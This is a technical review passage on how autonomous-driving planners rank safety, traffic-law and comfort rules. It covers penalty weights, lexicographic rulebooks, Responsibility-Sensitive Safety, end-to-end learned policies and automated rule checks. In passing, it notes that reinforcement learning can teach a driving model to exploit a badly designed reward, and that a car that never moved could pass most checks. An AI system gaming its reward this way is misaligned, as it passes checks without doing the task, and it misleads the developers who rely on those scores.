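When violations can be arbitrarily small, the shape of the penalty determines whether a large enough weight can prevent them entirely. Suppose a car gains one point of progress for every metre it goes beyond a stop line. If the penalty is *w* points per metre, any *w* above 1 keeps the car exactly at the line. If the penalty is *w* times the square of the distance, the car scores highest by overshooting by 1/(2*w*) metres, which is 5 centimetres when *w* is 10 and 5 millimetres when *w* is 100. The best overshoot is never zero, because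 the squared penalty for a very small overshoot is less than the progress gained.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, Daimler Truck's self-driving truck subsidiary, derive the general condition in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026). Their result covers convex problems, roughly those where a blend of two permissible plans is also permissible and scores at least as well as the blend of their scores. A set of weights reproduces the strict ranking's choice if and only if no other plan improves performance by more than it increases weighted violations. When penalties are proportional to the violation, the researchers can compute the full range of weights that work. But when the rule is constraining the car, as at the stop line, no finite weight on a squared penalty reproduces the choice exactly.

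Engineers commonly space their weights widely, for example in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1 for safety, traffic law and comfort. According to Hajieghrary and colleagues, the method doesn't depend on that spacing. In one of their examples with two ranked rules, any two weights above 1 are enough, even if the lower-ranked rule has the larger one. When they calibrated weights for simulated driving, the three tiers came out nearly equal in nine of eleven classes of scenario. Where the data constrained the weights, comfort needed at least about 89, but the widely spaced set they used for comparison gave it only 10.

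These weights don't stay valid for long, because the right range changes with the traffic. No single set remained valid throughout an episode, and a typical set was no longer valid by the next sample. The exact alternative is to optimise in sequence. The planner first minimises violations of the top tier, then minimises those of the next tier without increasing violations of the first, and so on. Three tiers and a performance goal require four optimisations for every decision, which is slow for a vehicle that replans ten times a second. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest using weights most of the time and switching to the sequence when a monitor detects that the weights may no longer be valid, but their monitor caught only some of the lapses.

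### When a tiny gain outranks a large loss

A planner that follows a strict ranking might drive badly even if it could compute the ranking instantly. In a strict, or lexicographic, ranking, the smallest improvement on a high rule justifies any sacrifice on the rules below it. For example, if the top rule is to minimize the risk of a collision, a car would have to brake hard to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of touching someone, whatever this does to its passengers or the traffic behind.

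One response is to count any risk below a threshold as zero. Wongpiromsarn replaces each rule's violation with max(*ρ* − *γ*, 0), where *ρ* is a measure of the risk of violation and *γ* is the amount the designer accepts. All trajectories within the threshold then tie on that rule, and the system uses the lower-ranked rules to choose between them.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a group of pedestrians is on the pavement 25 metres ahead. It can drive on, slow gently, brake to a stop, or keep its speed and move one metre out of its lane. The invented probabilities are as follows:

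- 98%: nobody steps into the road
- 0.1%: somebody steps out whatever the car does
- 0.9%: somebody crosses if the car slows at all, taking this as an invitation
- 1%: somebody crosses only if the car brakes hard

Driving on therefore carries a 0.1% chance of a collision. Slowing gently carries a 1% chance, although the collision would happen at a lower speed. Stopping or moving over avoids a collision in every case. The rules rank avoiding collisions first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come below these and are not ranked against each other.

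If the designer tolerates no risk, the car must brake to a stop, since moving over would break the lane rule. It would have to do the same beside every such group. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car drives on, because that breaks no other rule. If the designer accepts only a smaller chance but tolerates a one-metre departure from the lane, the car moves over. The car slows gently if the designer considers only the worst case and accepts an impact at the reduced speed but not at full speed.

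Thresholds answer the objection, but the result then depends heavily on a few numbers. A fleet that accepted a 0.1% risk of hitting a person in each of a million encounters would hit about a thousand people. A designer needs to consider the number of encounters when setting the threshold, and the right figure also depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate for rare behaviour.

Another reply is to rank groups of rules instead of single rules, as Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) do in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*. Every rule belongs to a group, and the groups are ranked from lowest to highest. Their controller first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If there isn't one, it relaxes the lowest group, then the next, keeping the violations as small as it can. When a pedestrian walks into the lane, for example, the car may drop below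 the minimum speed or change lanes, but it should still avoid hitting anyone. Within a group, a large loss on one rule can outweigh a small gain on another. Between groups, even a small gain on a higher-ranked rule still outweighs a large loss on a lower-ranked one. Broader groups therefore produce fewer absurd results, but they also give fewer guarantees that one rule will take priority over another.

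Xiao and colleagues also use their method to judge driving afterwards. A trajectory fails if the controller can find another that violates the rules less. This is fairer than failing every trajectory that breaks a rule, since sometimes no better option existed. However, the calculation uses the complete movements of everyone nearby, information the car did not have at the time, so a trajectory can fail even though it was a sensible choice when it was made.

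### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A rulebook can put collisions at the top without saying how a car should avoid them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, address this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that a car hemmed in on a busy motorway can do nothing to guarantee that nobody will hit it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and can cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

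1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule they calculate how far a car must stay behind the one in front. They assume the worst reasonable case, in which the front car brakes as hard as anyone could expect while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance is

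*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* that of the front car. The rear car takes a time *t* to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *B*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it accelerates at no more than 2 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². At maximum acceleration, the rear car covers 7.2 metres and reaches 14.9 m/s before braking, then needs another 27.7 metres to stop. The front car stops in 12.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore 7.2 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 metres, which is a gap of 1.6 seconds.

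When the distance falls below this minimum, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may take up to the response time to react, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. They extend the approach to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. If every road user followed these rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

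The safe distance depends heavily on the values chosen. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls from 23 metres to less than 14. If it must allow for the front car stopping instantly, the distance rises to 35 metres, and other drivers would keep pulling into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what each driver may assume about everyone else.

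Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the model as more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive safely. The model doesn't rank two manoeuvres that both meet the conditions, so a designer would still need other rules, perhaps placed below compliance with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rule about limited visibility is relevant to the Santa Monica collision, where a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Applying it there would require an assumption about how likely a child is to run out, and how fast.

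### Avoiding fault and reducing harm

Censi and colleagues propose a rulebook that takes account of liability. It ranks a rule against collisions that are the car's fault above a rule against collisions that someone else causes. They say that this fully captures the idea of Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. That seems too strong, because the ranking needs a definition of fault, which Mobileye's model supplies and the rulebook doesn't.

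One test of the idea used a planner for a car travelling at 9.5 m/s. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s, one in the opposite lane and the other going the wrong way in the car's own lane. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed about 13 metres to stop, so it was bound to hit one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, because this gave it more distance to brake and lowered the expected impact speed. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions in which the car would be at fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle.

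There is a good case for staying in the lane. The driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong, and the German ethics commission would not let those who create a risk sacrifice uninvolved people. Other drivers can also predict a car that keeps to its lane more easily than one that may swerve towards them.

But avoiding fault can increase harm. Suppose a car can either scrape a parked vehicle at 10 km/h, which would be its own fault, or stay where it is and meet a wrong-way driver head-on at 50 km/h, which would not. Under a strict liability-aware ranking, the car would choose the head-on crash, because any collision at fault ranks as worse than any collision without fault. The Mobileye model appears less rigid, since its fifth rule requires a car to avoid an accident that somebody else is causing, but only if it can do so without causing another.

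A designer could instead put harm to people first and use fault only to break ties. But exact ties almost never occur with a continuous measure such as impact speed, so fault would hardly ever affect the choice. In the planner test, the car would swerve into the innocent driver because that impact would be slightly slower. A threshold would help here too. By a rough calculation, the car would have slowed to about 4 m/s by the time it hit the wrong-way vehicle. If the rulebook treated all impacts below 5 m/s as equally minor, the two options would tie on harm and the car would choose based on fault. In a faster collision, it would choose based on harm. This seems better than always putting either harm or fault first, although somebody would have to justify the 5 m/s figure.

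Wongpiromsarn mentions a case from Romania in which a Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and collided with an oncoming car. The swerve might be acceptable under a ranking that puts an unprotected person first, even if the collision was foreseeable. It would not be acceptable under one that puts fault first, because the people in the oncoming car had no part in creating the danger.

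### Fitting a rulebook to human judgements

Chang and colleagues tried to find out whether a rulebook ranks driving as people do. Their benchmark, ScenicRules, has 19 rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ priority orders. To make the choice manageable, they sorted the rules into seven groups that a user can reorder. For an ambulance on duty, for example, a user might rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road.

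They compared the rulebook with an existing dataset called Reasonable Crowd, which has 92 driving scenarios. In each scenario, people had looked at pairs of possible trajectories and chosen the better one. Chang and colleagues left out progress and comfort, which the dataset couldn't test properly, and ranked the other five groups in this order:

1. safety-critical rules, such as not hitting anyone
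2. compliance with the road layout
3. rules that make driving safer without preventing an immediate danger
4. predictability to other road users
5. precautions against possible future risks

The rulebook agreed with the majority's choice in 80.9% of comparisons without any training on the data, close to the typical annotator's rate of about 84%. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, reached 82.3% after training on the human choices.

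Tuning the numbers in the rules, such as the required clearance, raised agreement with human choices to 81.8%. Chang and colleagues then fitted a separate priority order to each scenario. Their algorithm leaves safety-critical rules on top and tries swapping every pair of the other rule groups. It keeps the swap that most improves agreement and repeats until no swap helps. Agreement rose to 86.0%, or 85.1% when only neighbouring groups could be swapped. Some of this gain may be an artefact, since the algorithm seems to have chosen and scored each order on the same judgements. But the result still suggests that people don't apply one fixed ranking in every scenario.

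In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default rulebook ranks clearance above predictability, so the car should change lanes or otherwise move away. Most annotators wanted it to hold its course, so the algorithm moved predictability above clearance. Chang and colleagues attribute the annotators' preference to the pedestrians having caused the lack of space. It might be better to keep the original order and distinguish violations that the car causes from those that other people cause, as the liability-aware rulebook does for collisions.

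The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. When Chang and colleagues judged whether a car was on the correct side of the road by its centre instead of its whole outline, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed and agreement fell by about two percentage points. Changing how vehicles were classified as in front or to the side altered only 23 preferences but changed the deciding rule in 251 comparisons. Rewording a rule can therefore change the reason for a preference without changing the preference itself, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the rulebook to explain a decision.

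A ranking can agree with human judgement and still be wrong. The annotators compared trajectories on a screen, and a majority can prefer a manoeuvre that is unlawful or riskier than it looks.

Chang and colleagues also used the benchmark to look for failures in two simple driving programs, one following hand-written rules and the other trained by trial and error. They ran both in a simulator on 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 based on collision reports filed in California. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 77% and 99% of runs broke at least one rule. These rates are high partly because the rules cover comfort and keeping to the centre of the lane, and because the researchers deliberately searched for conditions that would cause trouble. The combinations of broken rules are more informative. In one scenario, an oncoming vehicle turned across the car's path. In one run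 the car failed to yield and hit it, and in another it swerved clear but left the road, a failure that a count of collisions would miss.

### A rulebook controller in real time

A ranking is useful on the road only if the car can apply it quickly enough. The Torc Robotics group tested a fast approximation of a strict ranking in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). The controller plans three seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers, for safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency, and penalises the square of each tier's violation with weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1. Only physical limits such as maximum braking are absolute, and even collision avoidance is enforced by a very large penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues say the weights favour the higher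 tiers but don't guarantee a strict ranking.

On a workstation, the controller typically found a plan in 28 milliseconds, but the slowest calculation took 5.7 seconds, far too long for a moving vehicle. With a 90-millisecond limit, the slowest took 104 milliseconds. About 12% of calculations reached the limit, and when they did, the controller used the best plan it had found so far.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on 150 scenes recorded by Waymo vehicles. On 16 safety and traffic rules, it scored 93.6% for compliance, against 93.7% for a replay of the recorded driving. Two other planners scored 91.8% and 91.5%. The researchers left out rules about staying close to the recorded path, on which the replay scores 100% by definition. Limiting the calculation time made little difference to the comparison.

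Some losses don't show in the averages. Compliance was 2.9 percentage points lower than in the replay for staying off surfaces a car can't cross, 2.3 lower for the speed limit and 2.1 lower for staying on the drivable surface. These losses were concentrated in the scenes where the controller departed furthest from the recorded path. The absolute scores are also inflated, because moments when a rule doesn't apply count as compliance. The simulator gave the controller perfect information about its surroundings, so the test provides little evidence of how it would perform with real sensors.

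The most useful test of the ranking was to remove the tiers by giving every rule the same weight. With equal weights of 10,000, the shortfall against the replay grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. With equal weights of 100 million, it was 1.03 points, so the differences between tiers helped and making every rule stricter did not.

The same group's finding that nearly equal weights can reproduce a strict ranking doesn't apply here, because this controller's penalties are proportional to the square of the violation rather than to the violation itself. When two rules conflict, the controller breaks both a little, and the ratio of their weights determines which it breaks more. Widely spaced weights shift most of the violation to the less important rule, but some always remains on the other. In the tests, the controller relaxed its collision-avoidance constraint, which includes a safety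 margin, on 2.5% of time steps, and its route-following constraint on about 17%.

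## How the driving software chooses a manoeuvre

A rulebook could settle in advance whether a car may enter the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, but whether the car's software contains anything like one depends on its design. In a modular system, separate programs handle perception, prediction and planning, and the planner compares possible paths using a formula that engineers wrote. In an end-to-end system, one neural network learns to turn sensor readings into a path without such a formula. GM's *Compound AI* describes an industry converging on mixtures of the two, though Tesla and the British company Wayve still argue for a single network.

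### A puddle in a modular system

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a two-way street when a deep puddle appears across its lane. Once other modules have located the puddle and predicted where nearby vehicles are going, the planner generates candidate trajectories, including driving through at full speed, slowing down and driving through, and going round the puddle in the oncoming lane.

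The planner first discards any candidate that breaks a constraint, such as a ban on entering the oncoming lane if a vehicle could arrive before the car has left it. Going round the puddle takes four seconds, in which the car covers 40 metres. A vehicle coming the other way at 14 m/s would cover 56 metres in that time. Since a vehicle might be just out of sight, the car needs a view of at least 96 metres of empty road. If a bend limits the view to 70 metres, the planner discards any manoeuvre that uses the oncoming lane, however bad the puddle is.

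If the view is long enough, the planner compares the three candidates using a cost function, typically a weighted sum like the one in the previous section. If the totals are 12 points for hitting the water at full speed, 5 for slowing down and driving through it, and 4 for going round, the car goes round because that total is the lowest. If the developer then adds 2 points to the penalty for crossing the line, the car slows down and drives through the water instead.

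A modular system therefore contains a written ranking. The constraints come first, and the weights decide among the manoeuvres that satisfy them. An engineer can read and change both. But if the perception software has no category for standing water, the car will drive through it at full speed, however large the penalty for doing so.

In his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, argues that the modules of a driving system may not pass on information needed to choose a manoeuvre. In one of Tesla's clips a car waits for chickens to cross, and in another it drives round geese that are standing still. The birds' leg movements show the difference, but a modular system could use them only if someone had thought to build a leg detector. Elluswamy also argues that independent rules can't settle whether to enter the oncoming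 lane to avoid a puddle, because the decision depends on the puddle, any oncoming cars and how far the car can see. This is a weak objection to the planner above, which considers all three together.

### The same puddle in an end-to-end system

Tesla's network takes in video from eight cameras, along with audio, the car's speed and the navigation instructions. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of this input amounts to about two billion tokens, or small units of data, which the network reduces to two numbers, the next steering and acceleration commands. If the car goes round a puddle, it does so because training adjusted the network's parameters until similar images produced a similar path, not because anyone assigned points to the puddle.

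Training usually begins with imitation learning. Engineers collect recordings of what a driver could see, *o*, and what the driver did, *a*\*. They then adjust the parameters *θ* of the learned policy *π* to make its actions as close as possible to the driver's. A common objective is to minimise the average squared error:

*L*(*θ*) = average of ‖*π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*o*) − *a*\*‖²

Nothing in this formula refers to safety or the law. In place of a ranking, the software relies on drivers' habits and on the developer's decisions about whose driving to copy and which scenes to include. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy wrote that cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and that training on human data teaches them human values. Human driving includes tailgating, and training on it teaches cars, at best, the values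 that people show when they drive.

Minimising the squared error can also produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. If half the drivers in the recordings moved two metres sideways to avoid the puddle and half drove straight through, the prediction with the smallest error is one metre sideways. The car would straddle the line with two wheels still in the water. Many newer systems avoid this by learning how probable each path is. They are trained to assign the recorded actions the highest probability they can, so they can represent both options without blending them.

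NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that learns by imitating drivers to produce both a path and a written reason for it. The paper treats imitation as only a proxy for what the driver was trying to achieve. A model trained this way can memorise common patterns and then fail in a new situation, or give a reason that contradicts its path.

They therefore follow imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions and receives a score, the reward, for each. The objective is to maximise the expected reward,

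*J*(*θ*) = E[*R*(*o*, *a*)], with the action *a* drawn from the policy *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>.

*Alpamayo-R1* generates a group of responses to the same scene and makes those with above-average rewards for the group more probable. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from what it learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning can make a model drive better than the people it copied, but it can also teach the model to exploit a badly designed reward.

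Here the developer does have to write down what matters. In *Alpamayo-R1*, part of the reward depends on the written reason, which another AI model grades from 0 to 5 and a simple program checks against the path. The rest depends on the path, with penalties for departing from the human driver's path, collisions and jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration). This second part is a weighted sum of the penalties, much like the modular planner's cost function.

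A network trained with a reward uses the reward's weights only during training. On the road, it produces a path without calculating the reward, so an engineer who wants collisions to count for more has to retrain it and then test whether its behaviour has changed. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* concludes that people should question the engineers who choose such objectives, because it makes no sense to treat the vehicle as having a moral duty not to kill.

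### What five developers disclose

**Tesla** describes its network's inputs and outputs in some detail, but not its rewards. In the release notes on Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), it attributes improvements "in a wide variety of driving scenarios" to an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage, but does not explain what earns a reward. It also says it has reduced "minor tailgating behaviors", which the network may have learned from human drivers, although Tesla gives no cause. In the talk, Elluswamy explained how engineers can attach probes to the network to examine how it represents the scene, but he did not mention a separate program that could reject its output.

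**Wayve** also uses one network to go from sensor input to motion. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company can't just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear, so the architecture has to be "safe by design". He did not explain which part of the architecture makes it safe. He was sceptical of combining rules with learning and said that such hybrids often get "the worst of both worlds", which casts doubt on the obvious candidate, a set of hard limits on the network's output.

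**Waymo** takes the opposite view. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios pointed out that the safety standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo because of its head start.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts are trained together, as in an end-to-end system. The model also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which other software can use to check the model's plans. A slower vision-language component gives hints about unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this component may suggest another route even though the lane is clear. Waymo trains smaller versions of the model to run in the car, partly by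 reinforcement learning in simulation.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, so the network's preferences count only among the trajectories that pass. Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based", so it is probably more than a list of written rules. The company does not disclose which traffic laws the layer treats as absolute, how often it rejects a trajectory, or what happens when every trajectory breaks a rule. The last matters most in difficult cases. For example, the car would get stuck behind a broken-down lorry unless the layer sometimes let it cross a solid line, which would require some ranking of exceptions.

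NVIDIA supplies the driver assistance in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA. The company says an end-to-end system does the core driving while a conventional one runs in parallel as a safeguard. Soares describes a similar pairing for a future robotaxi in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*. According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), the car chooses the safest and most comfortable of the paths that the two systems propose, and NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq said the chosen path is usually the end-to-end system's. The safest path is sometimes not the most comfortable, so the software must have some way of weighing safety against comfort, which none of these accounts explains.

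**Mobileye** keeps the most structure. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) divides driving into sensing, planning and acting, each with its own model or models. For planning, Mobileye places simulated road users on maps of real roads and lets them interact for billions of hours. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* identifies the method as reinforcement learning with many agents, but neither source specifies what the agents are rewarded for. Mobileye's presentation to investors shows that the safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety are still calculated separately, so people can read at least that requirement.

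The safe distances depend on an accurate estimate of where the lanes are. Mobileye therefore uses three subsystems: a primary one estimates the lanes' position, a guardian checks the estimate, and a fallback supplies another if the guardian rejects the first. The combination fails if the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its estimate, or if the guardian rejects the estimate and the fallback is wrong. If each subsystem fails at most once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, the combination fails at most about three times in a million. However, the failures may not be independent, because heavy rain or an unusual road layout could cause two subsystems to fail at once.

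### Training a model on the Highway Code

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward can teach a learned policy traffic rules that imitation did not teach it. The researchers, from the University of Surrey and George Washington University, started with a small vision-language model. They trained it to produce throttle, steering and a written explanation from a front-camera image, a description of the car's state and a navigation instruction.

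All the data came from CARLA, a driving simulator. The "expert" was an automated agent that followed a route, controlled its speed, and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. The researchers collected about 20,000 images of its driving and used four-fifths of them for imitation learning. They then applied reinforcement learning with feedback on three rules from the UK Highway Code:

- **Safe speed (Rule 125).** The car must not exceed the lowest of four limits, which depend on the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility.
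- **Following distance (Rule 126).** The car must leave its normal stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road conditions and the vehicle.
- **Priority of road users (Rule H).** The car must start to slow down in certain situations, such as when a pedestrian is at a zebra crossing or is waiting to cross a road that the car is turning into.

The formulas are the researchers' interpretation of the code. For example, if a wet road calls for twice the normal distance and poor visibility calls for one and a half times, the second formula requires only twice the distance when both apply, though a cautious driver might leave more.

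For each image, Dagda and colleagues sampled four candidate actions and used a simple model of the car's motion to project each one a short time ahead. A logic program then scored each applicable rule +1 if the action satisfied it and −1 if not. The reward was the average of these scores, plus 0.05 times the fraction of rules satisfied, minus the squared difference between the candidate and the expert's action. The team compared three training algorithms, which differ mainly in how they scale rewards within each group of four.

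On about 3,600 test images, the overall pass rate rose from 92.9% after imitation alone to 97.6% with the best algorithm. The other two algorithms reached 97.3% and 97.4%. The researchers also scored each rule from −1 (violated in every image where it applied) to +1 (never violated).

| Rule | Imitation only | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
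| Priority of road users | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The imitation-only model broke the priority rule every time the rule applied. It still passed 92.9% of checks overall, presumably because few of them involved giving way. Following distance improved least, which Dagda and colleagues say is because it depends on what other vehicles do.

The imitation-only model passed every speed check in clear weather and on wet roads, but only 43.6% on icy roads. After reinforcement learning, it passed them all. The researchers attribute the earlier failures to the model having learned to match demonstrations that did not always obey the rules. This is a general problem with imitation, because training minimises the difference between the model's actions and the expert's. A perfect copy would drive too fast on ice as often as the expert does, and more recordings of the same expert would not correct this, since they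 would only help the model match the expert more closely.

The study is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the imitation-only model was poor at imitation. Its average throttle error was 47%, presumably of the full range, and always choosing half throttle would never give an error above 50%. Reinforcement learning cut the error to 19%. Some of the original violations may therefore have come from poor imitation, and some of the improvement from more practice at imitation, which the reward also encouraged. Training with the imitation penalty alone would have helped to separate these effects.

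The researchers retrained the model with one rule at a time left out of the reward. Without the following-distance rule, violations of that rule rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. Violations of the priority rule rose from zero to 6.1% without the priority rule, but they also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and to 4.4% without the following-distance rule. Much of the benefit was therefore not specific to the priority rule.

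The ice labels may also be wrong. Dagda and colleagues describe the weather in their recordings as clear or rainy, and the separate vision-language model that labelled the road conditions may have labelled wet roads as icy. The test would not have revealed this because it used labels from the same model. The projection of the car's motion also ignores tyre slip, which is a serious omission on real ice. The trained model never drove, even in the simulator. It predicted actions for recorded images, so the test did not show whether small errors would build up over a journey.

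### Why an average is not a priority order

The reward weights all three rules equally. Suppose all three apply. An action that ignores a pedestrian but satisfies the speed and distance rules has an average score of (−1 + 1 + 1)/3, or one third. An action that gives way to the pedestrian but follows the car in front too closely gets the same score, so the choice between them depends on which is closer to the expert's action. An action that gives way but breaks both other rules scores minus one third, so the reward favours ignoring the pedestrian. A rulebook with the pedestrian rule at the top would rank giving way higher in both comparisons.

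Averaging also makes each rule count for less when more of them apply. Including the small bonus, satisfying a rule instead of breaking it adds 2.05 to the reward if no other rule applies, but only 0.68 if all three do. The penalty for departing from the expert's throttle can be as high as 1, so when all three rules apply and the expert breaks one, the reward can be higher for copying the violation than for obeying the rule. Because each check is pass or fail, the reward, like the ScenicRules score, does not depend on how badly the car breaks a rule.

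These weaknesses probably had little effect on the results, because slowing down usually helps with all three rules. The best model braked more and accelerated less than the other two. A car that never moved would pass nearly every check, and only the imitation penalty would count against it. A harder test would add a rule that sometimes requires the car to keep moving, such as not blocking a junction, and examine what the model does when that rule conflicts with the others.

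### Whether the software chooses at random

Learned policies try actions at random during training. Dagda and colleagues drew their four candidates from a bell curve around the model's prediction, because reinforcement learning needs alternatives to compare. They also trained each version three times with different random seeds, which affected both the order of the data and the sampling. The pass rate varied by about half a percentage point. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and their model can output its central prediction, which is always the same for the same input.

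Other models keep sampling on the road. *Alpamayo-R1* begins each plan with random numbers in place of the accelerations and curves of the next six seconds, then refines them in ten steps, each bringing them closer to something a driver might do in that scene. Different starting numbers can lead to different paths, so the car might go round the puddle on one run and through it on the next, given the same images. The random start selects among paths that training has made probable. If 70% of the drivers in the training data went round, a model that had learned perfectly by imitation would go round about 70% of the time. A developer can remove this source of variation by using the same starting numbers every time.

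None of the five companies says clearly in these accounts whether its production software samples this way. Waymo calls its onboard model "generative", which suggests sampling but doesn't establish it. Elluswamy praised neural networks for their "deterministic latency", but this refers to response time, and a network that takes the same time on every run can still produce different paths.

A system that never samples may still look as if it does, because its sensors are imperfect. The modular car needs to see 96 metres of empty road before it goes round the puddle. If it can see exactly 96 metres but its measurements are off by up to a metre, it will sometimes read 95 and stay in its lane, and sometimes read 97 and go round, even though the two approaches look identical to a passenger. The computer's workload can have a similar effect. The Torc Robotics controller used the best plan it had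 found when its time ran out, so a slower calculation could lead to a different manoeuvre.

Even a program with no randomness and perfect sensors would be hard to predict on a real street, because its actions affect what it senses next. If the car slows before a puddle, an oncoming driver may take this as an invitation and speed up, closing the gap the car was about to use. If the car slows a moment later, the other driver might wait. An engineer can replay a recording through the same program and get the same output every time, but the other driver in the recording will not react to anything the car does differently.

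## How to predict what the vehicle will do

Few outsiders can examine a company's driving software, and they would learn little from reading the parameters of a learned policy. Most predictions are therefore based on how the system has behaved in simulation or on the road, sometimes supplemented by a mathematical proof about one part of it. Different kinds of evidence support different predictions. Analysts can use a fleet's crash record, for example, to forecast roughly how many crashes the fleet will have next quarter, but not whether a particular car will give way at a particular crossing.

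### Turning a driving rule into an automatic check

A simulator can run far more overtaking manoeuvres than anyone could watch, so a program has to judge them. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance et al., 2021) shows how to write one for the UK Highway Code. Rule 162 requires drivers to make sure the road ahead is clear enough before they overtake. To make this measurable, a person first restates it as a condition that the nearest oncoming vehicle must be at least a safe distance away when the car begins to enter the next lane. The simulator records every vehicle's position in a database that also holds the outline of each lane. A query then finds the moment the car first overlaps the next lane, measures the distance to the oncoming vehicle and returns a pass or a fail.

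In the previous section's example, a car needed 96 metres of clear road to go round a puddle. A check using that distance would fail a car that crossed the line with an oncoming vehicle 80 metres away, even if the other driver braked and nobody was hurt. A count of collisions would miss the unsafe crossing. Somebody still has to choose the safe distance, because the rule doesn't give one.

Other checks cover a period before or after the key moment. A car should signal continuously for, say, five seconds before it enters a motorway exit lane, and once it has signalled, it should take the exit. Harper and colleagues note that many rules also depend on which manoeuvre the car is about to make, so the check may need the planner's current goal as well as the car's position.

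### TrafficSignBench

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) provides automatic checks for 34 traffic signs. The researchers placed the signs on the layouts of real Moscow streets and arranged each scene so that the sign would matter. At some junctions, for example, a convoy sets off along the main road just as the car arrives. In the tests of no-entry signs and banned turns, the forbidden road is the shortest way to the destination. The benchmark has 29 types of scenario, each with 100 street layouts and ten variations per layout, which makes 29,000 scenarios in total. The researchers kept 5,800 of them for testing.

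A planner passes if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Eight standard planners each passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the time. The pass rate of one of them, PlanT-2, rose from 5.9% to 72.3% after further training on successful runs by planners with built-in rules. The best planner with built-in rules passed 80.0% of the time.

The standard planners had no explicit access to the rules, so their poor scores are weaker evidence against them than they appear. When Smirnova and colleagues hid the signs' identity from the retrained PlanT-2, its pass rate on a sample of 580 scenarios fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. Much of its advantage over them may therefore come from having the sign as an input.

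The retrained planner broke the rule in only 3.4% of runs, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign and failed to reach the destination, for instance because it crashed or left the road. Its pass rate was 96.2% for speed signs and 57.2% for priority signs, so a useful prediction has to specify the kind of sign. Across nine planners, fewer collisions went with a higher overall pass rate, but had almost no relation to the pass rate on no-entry signs, banned turns and other routing rules, which a car can break without hitting anything.

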